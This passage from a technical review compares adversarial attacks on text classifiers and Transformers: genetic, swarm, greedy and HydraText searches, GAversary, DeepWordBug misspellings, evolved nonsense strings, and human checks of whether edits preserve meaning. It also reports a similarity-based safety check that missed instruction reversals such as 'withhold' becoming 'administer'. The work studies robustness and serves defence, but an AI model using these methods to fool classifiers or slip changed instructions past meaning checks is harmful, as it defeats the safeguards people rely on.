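| Alzantot and colleagues' rules | Greedy | 80.9% | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| WordNet | Genetic | 95.5% | 73.0% | 51.4% |
| WordNet | Greedy | 87.2% | 73.3% | 57.7% |
| WordNet | Swarm | 98.7% | 79.2% | 61.8% |
| Sememes | Greedy | 95.2% | 87.7% | 70.4% |
| Sememes | Swarm | 100.0% | 93.8% | 73.4% |

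In the table, the swarm did best with both sets of candidates it was paired with, but the choice of candidates made more difference than the choice of search. On SST-2, replacing Alzantot and colleagues' candidates with sememe-based ones raised the greedy search's success rate by 18.7 percentage points. Replacing the greedy search with the swarm then added another 6.1 points. The genetic algorithm did better than greedy search on the long IMDB reviews and slightly worse on the short texts.

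The table leaves out two combinations: the swarm with Alzantot and colleagues' candidates, and the genetic algorithm with sememes. Zang and colleagues print identical figures for these two in all six of their tests, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

### Evolving for similarity as well as success

A genetic algorithm that scores texts only by the wrong label's probability does not favor a text with two changes over one with ten, as long as both are under the cap. Multi-objective evolution scores each text on several goals. One text dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The search keeps texts that no other text dominates, so a barely altered text can survive alongside a heavily altered one that is closer to causing an error.

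Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) used three goals in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*. The first is the change in the attacked classifier's output probability. The second is the overlap with the original text, compared position by position. If two words in a ten-word text are changed, the two versions share eight of 12 distinct entries, which gives an overlap of 0.67. The third is the similarity between the sentence vectors a separate network computes for the two texts. At the end, a formula combines overlap, similarity and a language model's fluency score to choose one text.

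The best version of Mathai and colleagues' attack, which combined synonyms with typing errors, fooled a word-level LSTM on 63.5% of SST-2 sentences and 42.7% of IMDB reviews. With synonyms alone, the rates fell to 47.4% and 23.6%, slightly below those of DeepWordBug, an older attack that relies on typing errors. However, DeepWordBug changed 5.9 words per SST-2 sentence, compared with 2.2 for Mathai and colleagues' best version. Their low rates may be partly due to the search method, which can keep a text in the population because it is similar to the original, even if it is no closer to causing an error.

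Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* with a search called HydraText. It has two main goals, progress towards an error and few changed words, and uses similarity only to break ties. It therefore keeps at most one text for each number of changed words. In the worked example, it would keep the original review and text A but drop B, C and D, because A comes closer to an error with the same number of changes.

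Once a text flips the label, HydraText gives it the maximum progress score of 1, however confident the network is in its wrong answer. If swapping in "bland", "daft" and "horrific" flips the label, and the search later finds a text that flips it with only two swaps, the new text replaces the old one because it has the same score and fewer changes. To find such texts, HydraText can restore an original word or exchange one substitute for another, as well as make new swaps.

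Liu and colleagues tested HydraText against their LSTM on all the test reviews of suitable length that the model labelled correctly, which came to 2,067 IMDB reviews and 766 short reviews from MR. The swarm and HydraText both used sememes. The genetic algorithm and TextFooler, a greedy search that replaces the most important words first, used synonyms from embeddings.

| Search | IMDB success | Words changed | Queries | MR success | Words changed | Queries |
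|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 82.4% | 10.1% | 2,440 | 64.7% | 11.7% | 476 |
| Swarm | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2,929 | 87.2% | 9.5% | 391 |
| TextFooler | 99.7% | 5.6% | 214 | 88.5% | 10.6% | 102 |
| HydraText | 99.9% | 3.7% | 1,176 | 86.8% | 9.4% | 244 |

HydraText is most fairly compared with the swarm, because both chose from the same candidates. HydraText succeeded about as often, changed slightly fewer words and used far fewer queries. Its IMDB texts also scored higher on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, at 0.84 compared with 0.77 for the swarm's. But TextFooler, which doesn't use evolution, had almost the same success rate on IMDB with less than a fifth of HydraText's queries.

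### GAversary

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) introduced a genetic algorithm called GAversary, which stores only the changes to a text instead of the whole text. To turn "green grapes are very tasty" into "green apples are highly tasty", it records "apples" at position 2 and "highly" at position 4. This saves memory and makes combining two parents simple, since each recorded change in either parent has a 50% chance of passing to the child.

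GAversary also mutates text differently from Alzantot and colleagues' Perturb, which looks for words close to the one it is replacing. GAversary removes that word and uses the embeddings of up to four words on either side to estimate what would fit in the gap. From the words nearest to this estimate, it keeps the one that moves the victim's answer furthest towards an error. It doesn't check part of speech or overall similarity, and each text in the first generation already has up to five changes.

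Singh and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a convolutional network and the early Transformer BERT on the short MR film reviews and on AG News, which contains news items on four topics. They also ran two existing attacks. BAE uses BERT to suggest replacements, and A2T uses gradients to decide which words to replace first. The last two columns of the table refer to GAversary.

| Victim | Texts | Accuracy before | After A2T | After BAE | After GAversary | Words changed | Queries |
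|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Film | 77.86% | 38.56% | 24.95% | 7.04% | 20.4% | 89 |
| Convolutional | Film | 76.83% | 44.28% | 27.58% | 5.82% | 21.4% | 92 |
| BERT | Film | 84.24% | 59.76% | 36.49% | 19.51% | 20.7% | 133 |
| LSTM | News | 91.63% | 77.49% | 73.53% | 62.08% | 12.7% | 205 |
| Convolutional | News | 91.57% | 82.22% | 73.93% | 56.89% | 13.1% | 204 |
| BERT | News | 95.14% | 82.86% | 81.55% | 73.17% | 12.3% | 218 |

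GAversary cut the LSTM's accuracy on film reviews from 77.86% to 7.04%, so it succeeded on about 91% of the reviews that the network had labelled correctly. On news, it succeeded on only about 32%. The convolutional network, which has no hidden state, did about as badly as the LSTM on film reviews and somewhat worse on news.

GAversary did the most damage in every test, but it also had the most freedom to change words. On film reviews it changed about a fifth of them, while the other two attacks changed 11 to 14%. Its average of 20.4% is above the 20% cap that Alzantot and colleagues set, so many of its successes on the LSTM would have counted as failures in their test. Singh and colleagues also found some poor swaps, including several cases in which GAversary had replaced "the" with "per".

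On the LSTM, GAversary needed 1.6 times as many queries as BAE for film reviews and six times as many as A2T. It was still faster than BAE in that test, taking 98 seconds against 492 for a sample of reviews, probably because BAE has to run BERT to find its candidates. When the target was BERT itself, GAversary was about 4% slower than BAE.

The GAversary paper gives inconsistent settings. In the text, the population is 60 and the results stopped improving after 20 generations, but the settings table lists a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations. An average of 89 queries also looks low for either version, because the first generation alone would need 100 to 300 mutations, and each mutation requires comparing candidates on the victim model. GAversary's query counts may therefore not be comparable with those from other studies.

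### Does evolution beat cheaper search?

GAversary's lead over BAE and A2T could come from its evolutionary search, its different candidates or its lack of constraints, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Searching for a Search Method* that researchers often introduce a new search together with new candidates or constraints, then credit the search with the improvement. They therefore compared searches using the same candidates, constraints and victim models.

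The simplest searches in their comparison go through the text once and replace each word with its best candidate until the label flips. They can take the words in random order, or first delete each word in turn to see how much it matters. A full greedy search instead tries every swap at every position, makes the best one and starts again. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best texts at each stage. These are the results for an LSTM with WordNet synonyms:

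| Search | MR success | Queries | Yelp success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, random order | 71.8% | 22 | 74.6% | 98 |
| One pass, most important words first | 72.0% | 35 | 75.3% | 205 |
| Full greedy | 74.2% | 59 | 80.0% | 982 |
| Beam of eight | 76.0% | 222 | 82.3% | 6,240 |
| Genetic | 76.0% | 730 | 78.5% | 7,245 |
| Swarm | 76.6% | 1,179 | 84.4% | 17,145 |

The genetic algorithm does poorly here. On the longer Yelp reviews, it succeeded less often than the full greedy search and used seven times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues tested 15 combinations of victim model, texts and candidates, nine with BERT and six with the LSTM. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search with a width of eight in only one combination, 39.0% to 38.6%, and needed more queries in 11. The swarm's success rate was on average 1.2 percentage points higher than the beam search's,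 but it used more than six times as many queries.

Yoo and colleagues also compared the searches at equal query budgets. On Yelp and MR, the one-pass searches led when the budget was small, and the full greedy and beam searches overtook them as it grew. The genetic algorithm and the swarm lagged behind. Both used their published settings of 60 texts and 20 rounds, so a smaller population might have done better on a small budget. The genetic algorithm also had stricter rules than in its original version. It could change each word only once and had to check the constraints again after mixing two parents.

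The choice of search method mattered much less than the choice of candidate replacement words. On Yelp, the genetic algorithm's success rate against the LSTM was 51.3% with synonyms from embeddings and 98.3% with sememes. With the embedding synonyms, the success rates of all the searches were between 47.4% (the random pass) and 54.9% (the swarm). An evolved attack's high success rate may therefore be due more to a loose definition of a synonym than to evolution.

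*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the original tests of both evolutionary methods, replacing each method's search with a local search but keeping its candidate substitutes. The local search keeps only one text. At each step, it tries every possible way to replace an original word, restore one or exchange one substitute for another, then makes the best change. It stops when the attack succeeds or no change improves the score.

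On 2,698 IMDB reviews and an LSTM like the one that Alzantot and colleagues attacked, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 94.6% with an average of 2,257 queries. The local search succeeded on 99.3% with 665 queries, and it changed 5.0% of the words instead of 8.0%. The next table gives success rates and average queries for the swarm's own test, with sememes and a BiLSTM:

| Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
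|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | 99.8%, 3,613 queries | 93.7%, 1,269 queries | 72.8%, 2,931 queries |
| Local search | 99.9%, 2,220 queries | 94.1%, 295 queries | 74.7%, 246 queries |
| Full greedy | 99.8%, 2,103 queries | 93.6%, 257 queries | 74.5%, 173 queries |

In Zang and colleagues' results, swarm search was six points ahead of greedy search on SST-2, probably because their greedy search fixed in advance the order in which to replace words. A greedy search that rechecks the whole text after every swap does as well as the swarm, and on short texts it still needs far fewer queries.

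Greedy search, which chooses the best single swap each time, works this well mostly without a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee applies if every swap helps less once others are in place, a property called submodularity. When Liu and colleagues checked 300 texts on three networks, one of them a BiLSTM, the property held exactly for only one text. In one review, a swap raised BERT's probability for the wrong label by about 0.0000029 on its own and by 0.0000048 after another swap. Swaps can therefore reinforce each other, and a population could in principle find combinations that a greedy search misses, though in these tests that seldom decided the outcome.

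Evolution is more clearly useful when the attacker sees only the predicted label, because a greedy search then has no scores for ranking its first swaps. The label-only version of HydraText keeps texts with different numbers of random swaps until one flips the label, then looks for texts that flip it with fewer changes. It succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews, 93.7% of MR reviews and 94.6% of AG News items against the LSTM.

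The last two rates are higher than the 86.8% and 70.1% that HydraText achieved with full scores. Having less information can't have helped the attacker, so most of the difference is probably due to the label-only version's different list of synonyms. Liu and colleagues compared this version only with another genetic algorithm, which it beat on all three collections, so we don't know whether a simpler label-only search would have done as well.

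With a different fitness function, an evolutionary search can also evolve nonsense that a network labels with confidence, or short token sequences that disrupt a Mamba model's memory. These searches don't have to start from a real text or keep its meaning.

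## Do the altered texts still mean what they meant?

An attack counts as successful when the network's label changes, even if the right answer has changed too, as it does when "superb" replaces "terrible". In symbols, let f be the network, x the original text, x' the altered text and r the right answer:

```
counted as a success:   f(x) = r(x)   and   f(x') ≠ r(x)
a real error:           f(x') ≠ r(x')
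```

The two conditions are guaranteed to agree only if r(x') = r(x). If there are only two labels and an edit reverses the right answer, a "fooled" network that switches labels is correct, and one that keeps its old label is wrong.

### What an edit has to preserve

An altered text can show that the network is wrong even if its meaning has changed, as long as the right answer hasn't, and that depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, gives the example of replacing "kid" with "girl". The swap is harmless in most film reviews, but it can change the right answer in an entailment task, because a sentence about a running kid doesn't establish that a girl is running. A swap can also change the right answer while keeping the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives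 the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

Most attacks aim to preserve more than the right answer. There are two ways to check each requirement:

| What should stay the same | Asking people | Automatic substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Label the altered text | Another model's label |
| Meaning | Rate whether the edit preserved it | Similarity of embeddings |
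| Grammar | Say whether the edit added errors | Grammar checker |
| Plausibility | Guess whether a computer altered the text | Classifier trained to spot altered text |

How much grammar and plausibility matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Odd wording can give away a phishing email, but people who download a pirated document won't mind it.

A search may try thousands of texts, so it has to rely on automatic checks, which miss many errors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 grammatical news items. LanguageTool, a grammar checker that some attacks use, reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

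### Why similarity scores miss reversals

The usual automatic test of meaning is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a sentence's embedding is the average of its word embeddings, all of equal length and at right angles to each other. Two ten-word sentences that share nine words have a similarity of 0.9, even if the tenth word is "terrible" in one and "superb" in the other. A faithful ten-word paraphrase that shares only three words with the original scores 0.3.

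Real sentence encoders are more sophisticated but have a similar weakness. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a safety check meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction changed meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.9608, and the check raised an alarm only below 0.60. It missed all 56 harmful changes tested. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports two nearly identical sentences whose similarity rises from 0.96 to 0.98 when one is negated.

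The weakness is partial. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase above the reversal in about 79 to 90% of pairs. But the test sets were small, and the attacks discussed here mostly used older encoders.

Chiang and Lee tested one of these older encoders on news items by replacing the words that TextFooler had changed. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the score above roughly 0.80, and attacks often require only 0.85 or less.

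Ordinary embeddings of single words also have trouble separating opposites. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) note in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* that raising the similarity threshold often doesn't help. The counter-fitted embeddings that Alzantot and colleagues used separate antonyms well, but Chiang and Lee found that these embeddings are poor at distinguishing synonyms that fit a word's sense in context from those that don't. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" when a travel agent recommends caution, but not when a reviewer recommends a film.

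Attacks that replace words with synonyms often choose a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. In an attack on BERT that used WordNet, only 20% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the text, and 75% were synonyms for some other sense. These figures are approximate because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement and a program decided which sense applied.

Word substitution can change a text's meaning by replacing one name with another, because names occur in similar contexts and therefore have similar embeddings. In one news item, TextFooler changed the location of a group of arthritis patients from Singapore to Malaysia.

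### What readers make of the altered texts

Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 film reviews that their genetic algorithm had altered to fool an LSTM. The volunteers' responses matched the original sentiment 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also compared the altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small, but it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

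Jin and colleagues got similar results for 100 short film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a BiLSTM. Two judges worked on each task. Their labels for the original and altered texts agreed in 92% of cases, and they rated the grammar of the altered texts 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. The similarity score was 0.91, where 1 means similar, 0.5 ambiguous and 0 dissimilar.

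Morris and colleagues thought people would rate similarity generously, because two texts that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The genetic algorithm's edits to reviews, made to fool an LSTM, averaged 2.70, and TextFooler's edits, made to fool BERT, averaged 3.28, both well below 4 ("agree").

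The 2.70 is consistent with the 92.3%, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be obviously negative. The edits therefore seem to have preserved sentiment much better than meaning, and sentiment determines whether a sentiment classifier has made an error.

The largest human study had 378 participants. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed them original reviews mixed with reviews that nine attacks had altered to fool DistilBERT, a small Transformer. The reviews were at most 50 words long. The table shows four of the attacks:

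| Attack | Readers gave the right label | Readers thought a computer had altered it |
|---|---|---|
| None (original reviews) | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Faster version of the genetic algorithm | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| Swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

People mislabelled 11% of the original reviews. Their accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler and the genetic algorithm, which both take synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, did not differ significantly from their accuracy on the originals. They were much less accurate on texts from the swarm, which uses sememes, and from BAE, which uses BERT. Some of the high success rate of sememes against LSTMs may therefore come from edits that changed the correct label.

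Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the share of words changed (the perturbation rate) had no detectable effect on whether readers labeled a text correctly. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack's texts are valid, although texts with more changes did seem less clear and more suspicious.

More recent attacks still often change a text's meaning. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) fooled a BiLSTM and two Transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, on several kinds of misinformation. On fact-checking texts, it succeeded against RoBERTa 100% of the time, with an automatic score of 0.84 out of 1 for preserving meaning. But human judges who read a sample of the altered fact-checking texts found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The attack chose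 replacements that were likely in context according to a language model, and a likely word can still reverse a sentence's meaning. Nearly all the texts in the sample targeted RoBERTa, so the judges' findings are weak evidence about the BiLSTM.

*LBA* (2026), a label-only attack, asked ten volunteers to label texts that its method and four others had altered to fool BERT. On short film reviews, 63 to 70% of the labels matched those of the original texts. On the longer IMDB reviews, the figure was 64% for the weakest attack and 87 to 91% for the other four. GPT-4o, also used as a judge, labelled 91.5% of the original short reviews correctly but only 61 to 66% of the altered ones. *LBA* also attacked an LSTM but had nobody judge those texts.

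### How far success falls under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then changed TextFooler's limits to match human judgment. They asked people about pairs of words and pairs of texts at different similarity levels, and chose the levels at which people generally agreed that the meaning survived. This gave a minimum similarity of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts. They also rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error. The victim in all these tests was BERT:

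| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

On two entailment datasets, attack success fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Without it, success rose to between 53% and 87%. The grammar check made almost no difference.

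Strict limits also exclude good edits, so the remaining 5 to 15% doesn't measure how many of TextFooler's original successes were valid. Chiang and Lee found that different forms of the same word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", tended to be closer together than true synonyms. A high similarity threshold therefore keeps many ungrammatical changes of word form and throws out real synonyms.

The figures also can't be assumed to hold for recurrent networks, because Morris and colleagues did not attack an LSTM under the strict limits. The nearest evidence comes from Yoo and colleagues, who found that switching from sememe-based substitutes to synonyms from embeddings roughly halved the genetic algorithm's success rate against an LSTM on Yelp reviews. That suggests a large effect for LSTMs too, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were valid.

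### Reading the edits themselves

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that GAversary and the two attacks they compared it with all replace names and abbreviations, for instance swapping Melbourne for another Australian city or one set of initials for another. These edits make a news item false but rarely change its topic, so a topic classifier that switches labels has still made an error.

The altered film reviews are harder to judge. In one, GAversary changed "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping". It also changed "figures", meaning people in a true story, to "numerals". The review is now very odd but still favourable, so BERT's new label was wrong. BAE altered the same review by changing "powerful" to "short", which removes some of the praise. In another review, BAE replaced "tears" with "greed" and "melodrama" with "shame", and it is no longer clear that the writer liked the film.

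None of the printed examples comes from the LSTM. Singh and colleagues report no human study for that network, only automatic similarity scores of 0.84 on film reviews and 0.88 on news. They used the same encoder that gave random common words scores above about 0.80 in Chiang and Lee's test. GAversary's success rate of about 91% on film reviews therefore measures only how often the label changed, and an unknown share of the new labels were correct for the altered texts.

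### Do the remaining failures matter?

Defenders of these attacks can fairly reply that a smaller number of valid failures still reveals a defect. One of Jin and colleagues' examples for the BiLSTM is a review that calls a film's characters "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the label flipped. Hardly any reader would judge the review differently because of those changes. Even under the strict limits, Morris and colleagues found 825 altered texts that fooled BERT, starting from 9,595 training sentences. In one, the only change was from "film" to "films".

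Some valid failures are more serious than others. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, changing "clever bits" to "clever traits" moved BERT from 61% confidence in negative to 57% in positive, but the review was mixed and BERT's confidence was low to begin with. Another example is much more serious, because replacing "passable" with "presentable" moved BERT from 99% negative to 87% positive.

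An attack's rate of real errors is roughly its reported success rate multiplied by the share of altered texts whose right answer stayed the same. For the genetic algorithm against the LSTM, 97% times 92.3% is about 90%, if the volunteers' responses reflect what the texts mean. For *LBA* against BERT on short reviews, 94% times 70% is about 66%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since people mislabel some unaltered reviews too. GAversary's rate against the LSTM can't be estimated this way because there are no human judgments of its altered texts.

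Comparing the success rates of two attacks is also misleading if their limits differ. TextFooler's published rates were higher than the genetic algorithm's because it accepted worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits against BERT, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, succeeding 95.0% of the time to TextFooler's 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

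## Can meaningless text receive a confident label?

It is often debatable whether an altered review still means the same thing, but a string of random words has no meaning to preserve. If no label fits a text, a network that gives it any label with high confidence is overconfident. Researchers first searched for such inputs among images.

### Evolved pictures

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures that people can't recognise but that image networks label with near certainty. Their search starts from random pixels and changes some of them at random. The network then scores the new picture for every class, and the search keeps it for each class where it beats the previous best. The result doesn't have to resemble any original picture.

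The search needed fewer than 50 generations to fool a network that reads handwritten digits. It found unrecognisable pictures for all ten digits, each labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had a picture that scored 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes and repeated shapes. This raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

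Many of these pictures contained part of the object they were labeled as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. The search had found features that distinguish one class from the others, and AlexNet assigned the label with high confidence even though the rest of the object was missing. A text classifier might likewise need only a few distinctive words.

### Evolved strings of words

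Di Giovanni and Brambilla (2020) ran the closest experiment on text in *EFSG* (Evolutionary Fooling Sentences Generator). Their algorithm builds a string of random words from the training texts, makes 5,000 copies and replaces one word in each. It then selects, mixes and mutates the strings much as Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm does, but it has no original text, list of synonyms or language model to protect meaning.

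Di Giovanni and Brambilla tried this on two tasks. In the first, the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and the search evolves nine-word strings. In the second, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the search keeps one real sentence fixed and evolves a 12-word string to pair with it.

A score above 0.5 is enough for a positive label, but Di Giovanni and Brambilla used thresholds of 0.975 for grammar and 0.9775 for paraphrase. They chose these values so that 75% of the genuine positive examples in the training data would exceed them. A string above the threshold therefore scores higher than at least a quarter of the genuine examples.

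The attacks targeted the Transformers BERT and RoBERTa. BERT gave "resigned luscious students sang the phrase sick taste alex" a grammar score of 0.990, and RoBERTa gave "satisfy please you'll the get will so must cops" a score of 0.9997. Paraphrase was more difficult. Di Giovanni and Brambilla tried six other real sentences, and the search found no convincing partner for three of them. It also found no string above the threshold for the larger version of BERT or for RoBERTa.

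The correct label for these strings is "ungrammatical" in the first task and "not a paraphrase" in the second, so the confident predictions are errors. Such strings would fall outside the task of a film-review classifier that has to choose between positive and negative, because neither label would be correct.

EFSG needs only the model's score, so it would run on an LSTM without changes, but no one seems to have published the experiment on a recurrent classifier. EFSG also needs 625,000 queries to score 5,000 strings in each of 125 generations, compared with nearly 5,000 for a full run of Alzantot and colleagues' search.

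### Deleting words until almost nothing is left

The most detailed evidence on models with recurrent layers comes from a method that starts with a real text and takes words away. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, call it input reduction:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its answer.
2. Estimate how much the model's confidence in that answer would fall if each word were missing.
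3. Delete the word that matters least.
4. If the answer is still the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

Step 2 uses a gradient estimate like HotFlip's. Feng and colleagues also used beam search to find the shortest text that still gives the same answer.

In one example from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, the passage says that one football team, the Broncos, practised at Stanford University and that another, the Panthers, used a different site. The model marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, and has a confidence for each. These are four of the steps:

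| Question | Confidence in the start | Confidence in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first deletion removes "Broncos", so a reader can no longer tell which team the question is about. The model's confidence hardly changes until "Where" is deleted too.

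In another example, the question is what Tesla spent Astor's money on, and the answer in the passage is experiments in Colorado Springs. Input reduction cuts the question to the single word "did". The model gives the same answer, and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91. Confidence on SQuAD fell slightly overall, so this rise isn't typical.

Feng and colleagues also tested entailment pairs from SNLI, shortening only the second sentence, and VQA, a set of questions about pictures. For each task, they took 200 examples the model had answered correctly and asked people to answer either the full or the reduced versions. The SQuAD scores measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

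| Task | Average words left | People's score, full text | People's score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.50 | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.50 | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.11 | 40.60 |

The 1.50-word average covers all three SNLI labels. The model's score on the reduced texts is perfect by design, because the method keeps the model's answer unchanged.

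People's scores fell a lot on SQuAD, VQA and SNLI's entailment pairs, but much less on SNLI's neutral and contradiction pairs. A leftover word may sometimes give a real hint, or people may guess "neutral" or "contradiction" when they see no connection. But the model's answers are not always sensible guesses. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man and woman dancing in the street, and input reduction cut the second to the single word "dancing". The model labelled this pair a contradiction with 70.6% confidence, although the word fits the first sentence.

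All three models contain recurrent layers, but none is a plain recurrent classifier:

| Task | Recurrent part | Other main parts |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | A BiLSTM reads the passage | Attention links the passage to the question |
| SNLI | One BiLSTM reads both sentences, and another combines the comparisons between them | Matching layers compare the sentences |
| VQA | An LSTM reads the question | A convolutional network processes the picture, and attention picks out regions |

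The experiment therefore can't show that the recurrent layers cause the overconfidence, and there is some evidence that they don't. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the reduced SNLI inputs to a different, attention-based model, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. They report similar results for sentiment analysis and a quiz game, which would be closer to the usual LSTM classifier, but give no figures.

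### Shuffled sentences

Shuffling a text, unlike deleting most of it, keeps all the words and changes only their order. A recurrent network should detect this change because it processes words in sequence.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, made entailment pairs meaningless in nine ways, such as sorting the words alphabetically, reversing them, or replacing the less important half with random words. Two versions of ESIM, an entailment model built on LSTMs, kept their labels on 73.5% and 75.8% of the garbled pairs. Picking one of the three labels at random would give 33.3%. People who tried to reconstruct the garbled pairs found the right label only 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact pairs.

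That shows the LSTM models were insensitive to nonsense, but not that they labeled it with high confidence. Gupta and colleagues report confidence only for Transformers. It was very high, averaging about 95% for RoBERTa on the garbled pairs from the same collection.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) compared how confident different networks were on shuffled text. They made 100 versions of each sentence pair, shuffling the words within each sentence so that none stayed in its original position. Where a BiLSTM had labelled the original pair correctly, it gave the same label to 80% of the shuffled versions. But the BiLSTM and the other older networks were less confident than the Transformers, spreading their probability more evenly over the three labels. Sinha and colleagues suggest that being a worse model has some benefit here. The BiLSTM labelled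 only 66% of the intact pairs correctly, compared with 91% for RoBERTa.

Shuffled sentences can still carry some meaning. Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs. One got 58% right, well above chance, and the other got 38%. Some of the labels that stay the same after shuffling may therefore rest on real evidence in the words.

### A wrong label and a confident wrong label

The network's confidence in its wrong answers also varies widely among attacks that start from real texts, and much of the difference comes from when the attack stops. The search by Alzantot and colleagues stops at the first text that gets the wrong label, so it usually doesn't have to raise the confidence in that label much above 50%. The "horrific" review flipped at 59.8%, and the three other film reviews printed in the paper flipped at 51.0%, 59.9% and 63.0%. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't give the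 confidence for all 1,000 reviews.

DeepWordBug is quite different. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, designed it to find the words that matter most and misspell them. They tried several ways of ranking the words, two of which suit a network that reads in order:

```
head score of word i  =  F(words 1 to i)  −  F(words 1 to i−1)
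tail score of word i  =  F(words i to n)  −  F(words i+1 to n)
```

The head score measures how far the network's score for a text moves when it reads a word, and the tail score measures how much the word still matters once the network has read everything after it. In the toy network, reading "dull" moves the state by −0.664. But the final state is −0.211 with "dull" and would be −0.050 without it, so the tail score is only −0.161. When Gao and colleagues attacked a BiLSTM on eight collections of texts, attacks guided by the tail score cut the network's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, compared with 44% for the head score.

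The misspellings work because a word-level network replaces every word outside its vocabulary, such as "thuosands", with the same "unknown" token. A typing error that a reader barely notices therefore effectively deletes the word from the network's input.

Gao and colleagues looked at the BiLSTM's confidence on a collection of spam and ordinary emails. They report that 90% of the altered emails produced a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. This must mean 90% of the successful attacks, because the network still labelled 48% of the emails correctly under the same attack.

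Even so, these errors are far more confident than Alzantot and colleagues' examples, probably for two reasons. First, DeepWordBug keeps editing after the label flips until it has used its whole allowance, which was 30 character edits in this test. Second, the "unknown" token was itself a sign of spam, since about 70% of its occurrences in the data were in spam emails. Each misspelling in an ordinary email therefore removed a useful word and added evidence for the wrong label.

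After the attack misspelled more than half the words in a short work email about a gas pipeline system, the text was close to nonsense and its spam score had risen from 0.00 to 1.00. The 90% figure shows that an attack can drive a BiLSTM to high confidence in a wrong label, but it doesn't measure how confident the BiLSTM usually is when it errs.

### Why confidence survives nonsense

A classifier turns its label scores z into probabilities with a function called softmax:

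```
p_k = exp(z_k) / ( exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_n) )
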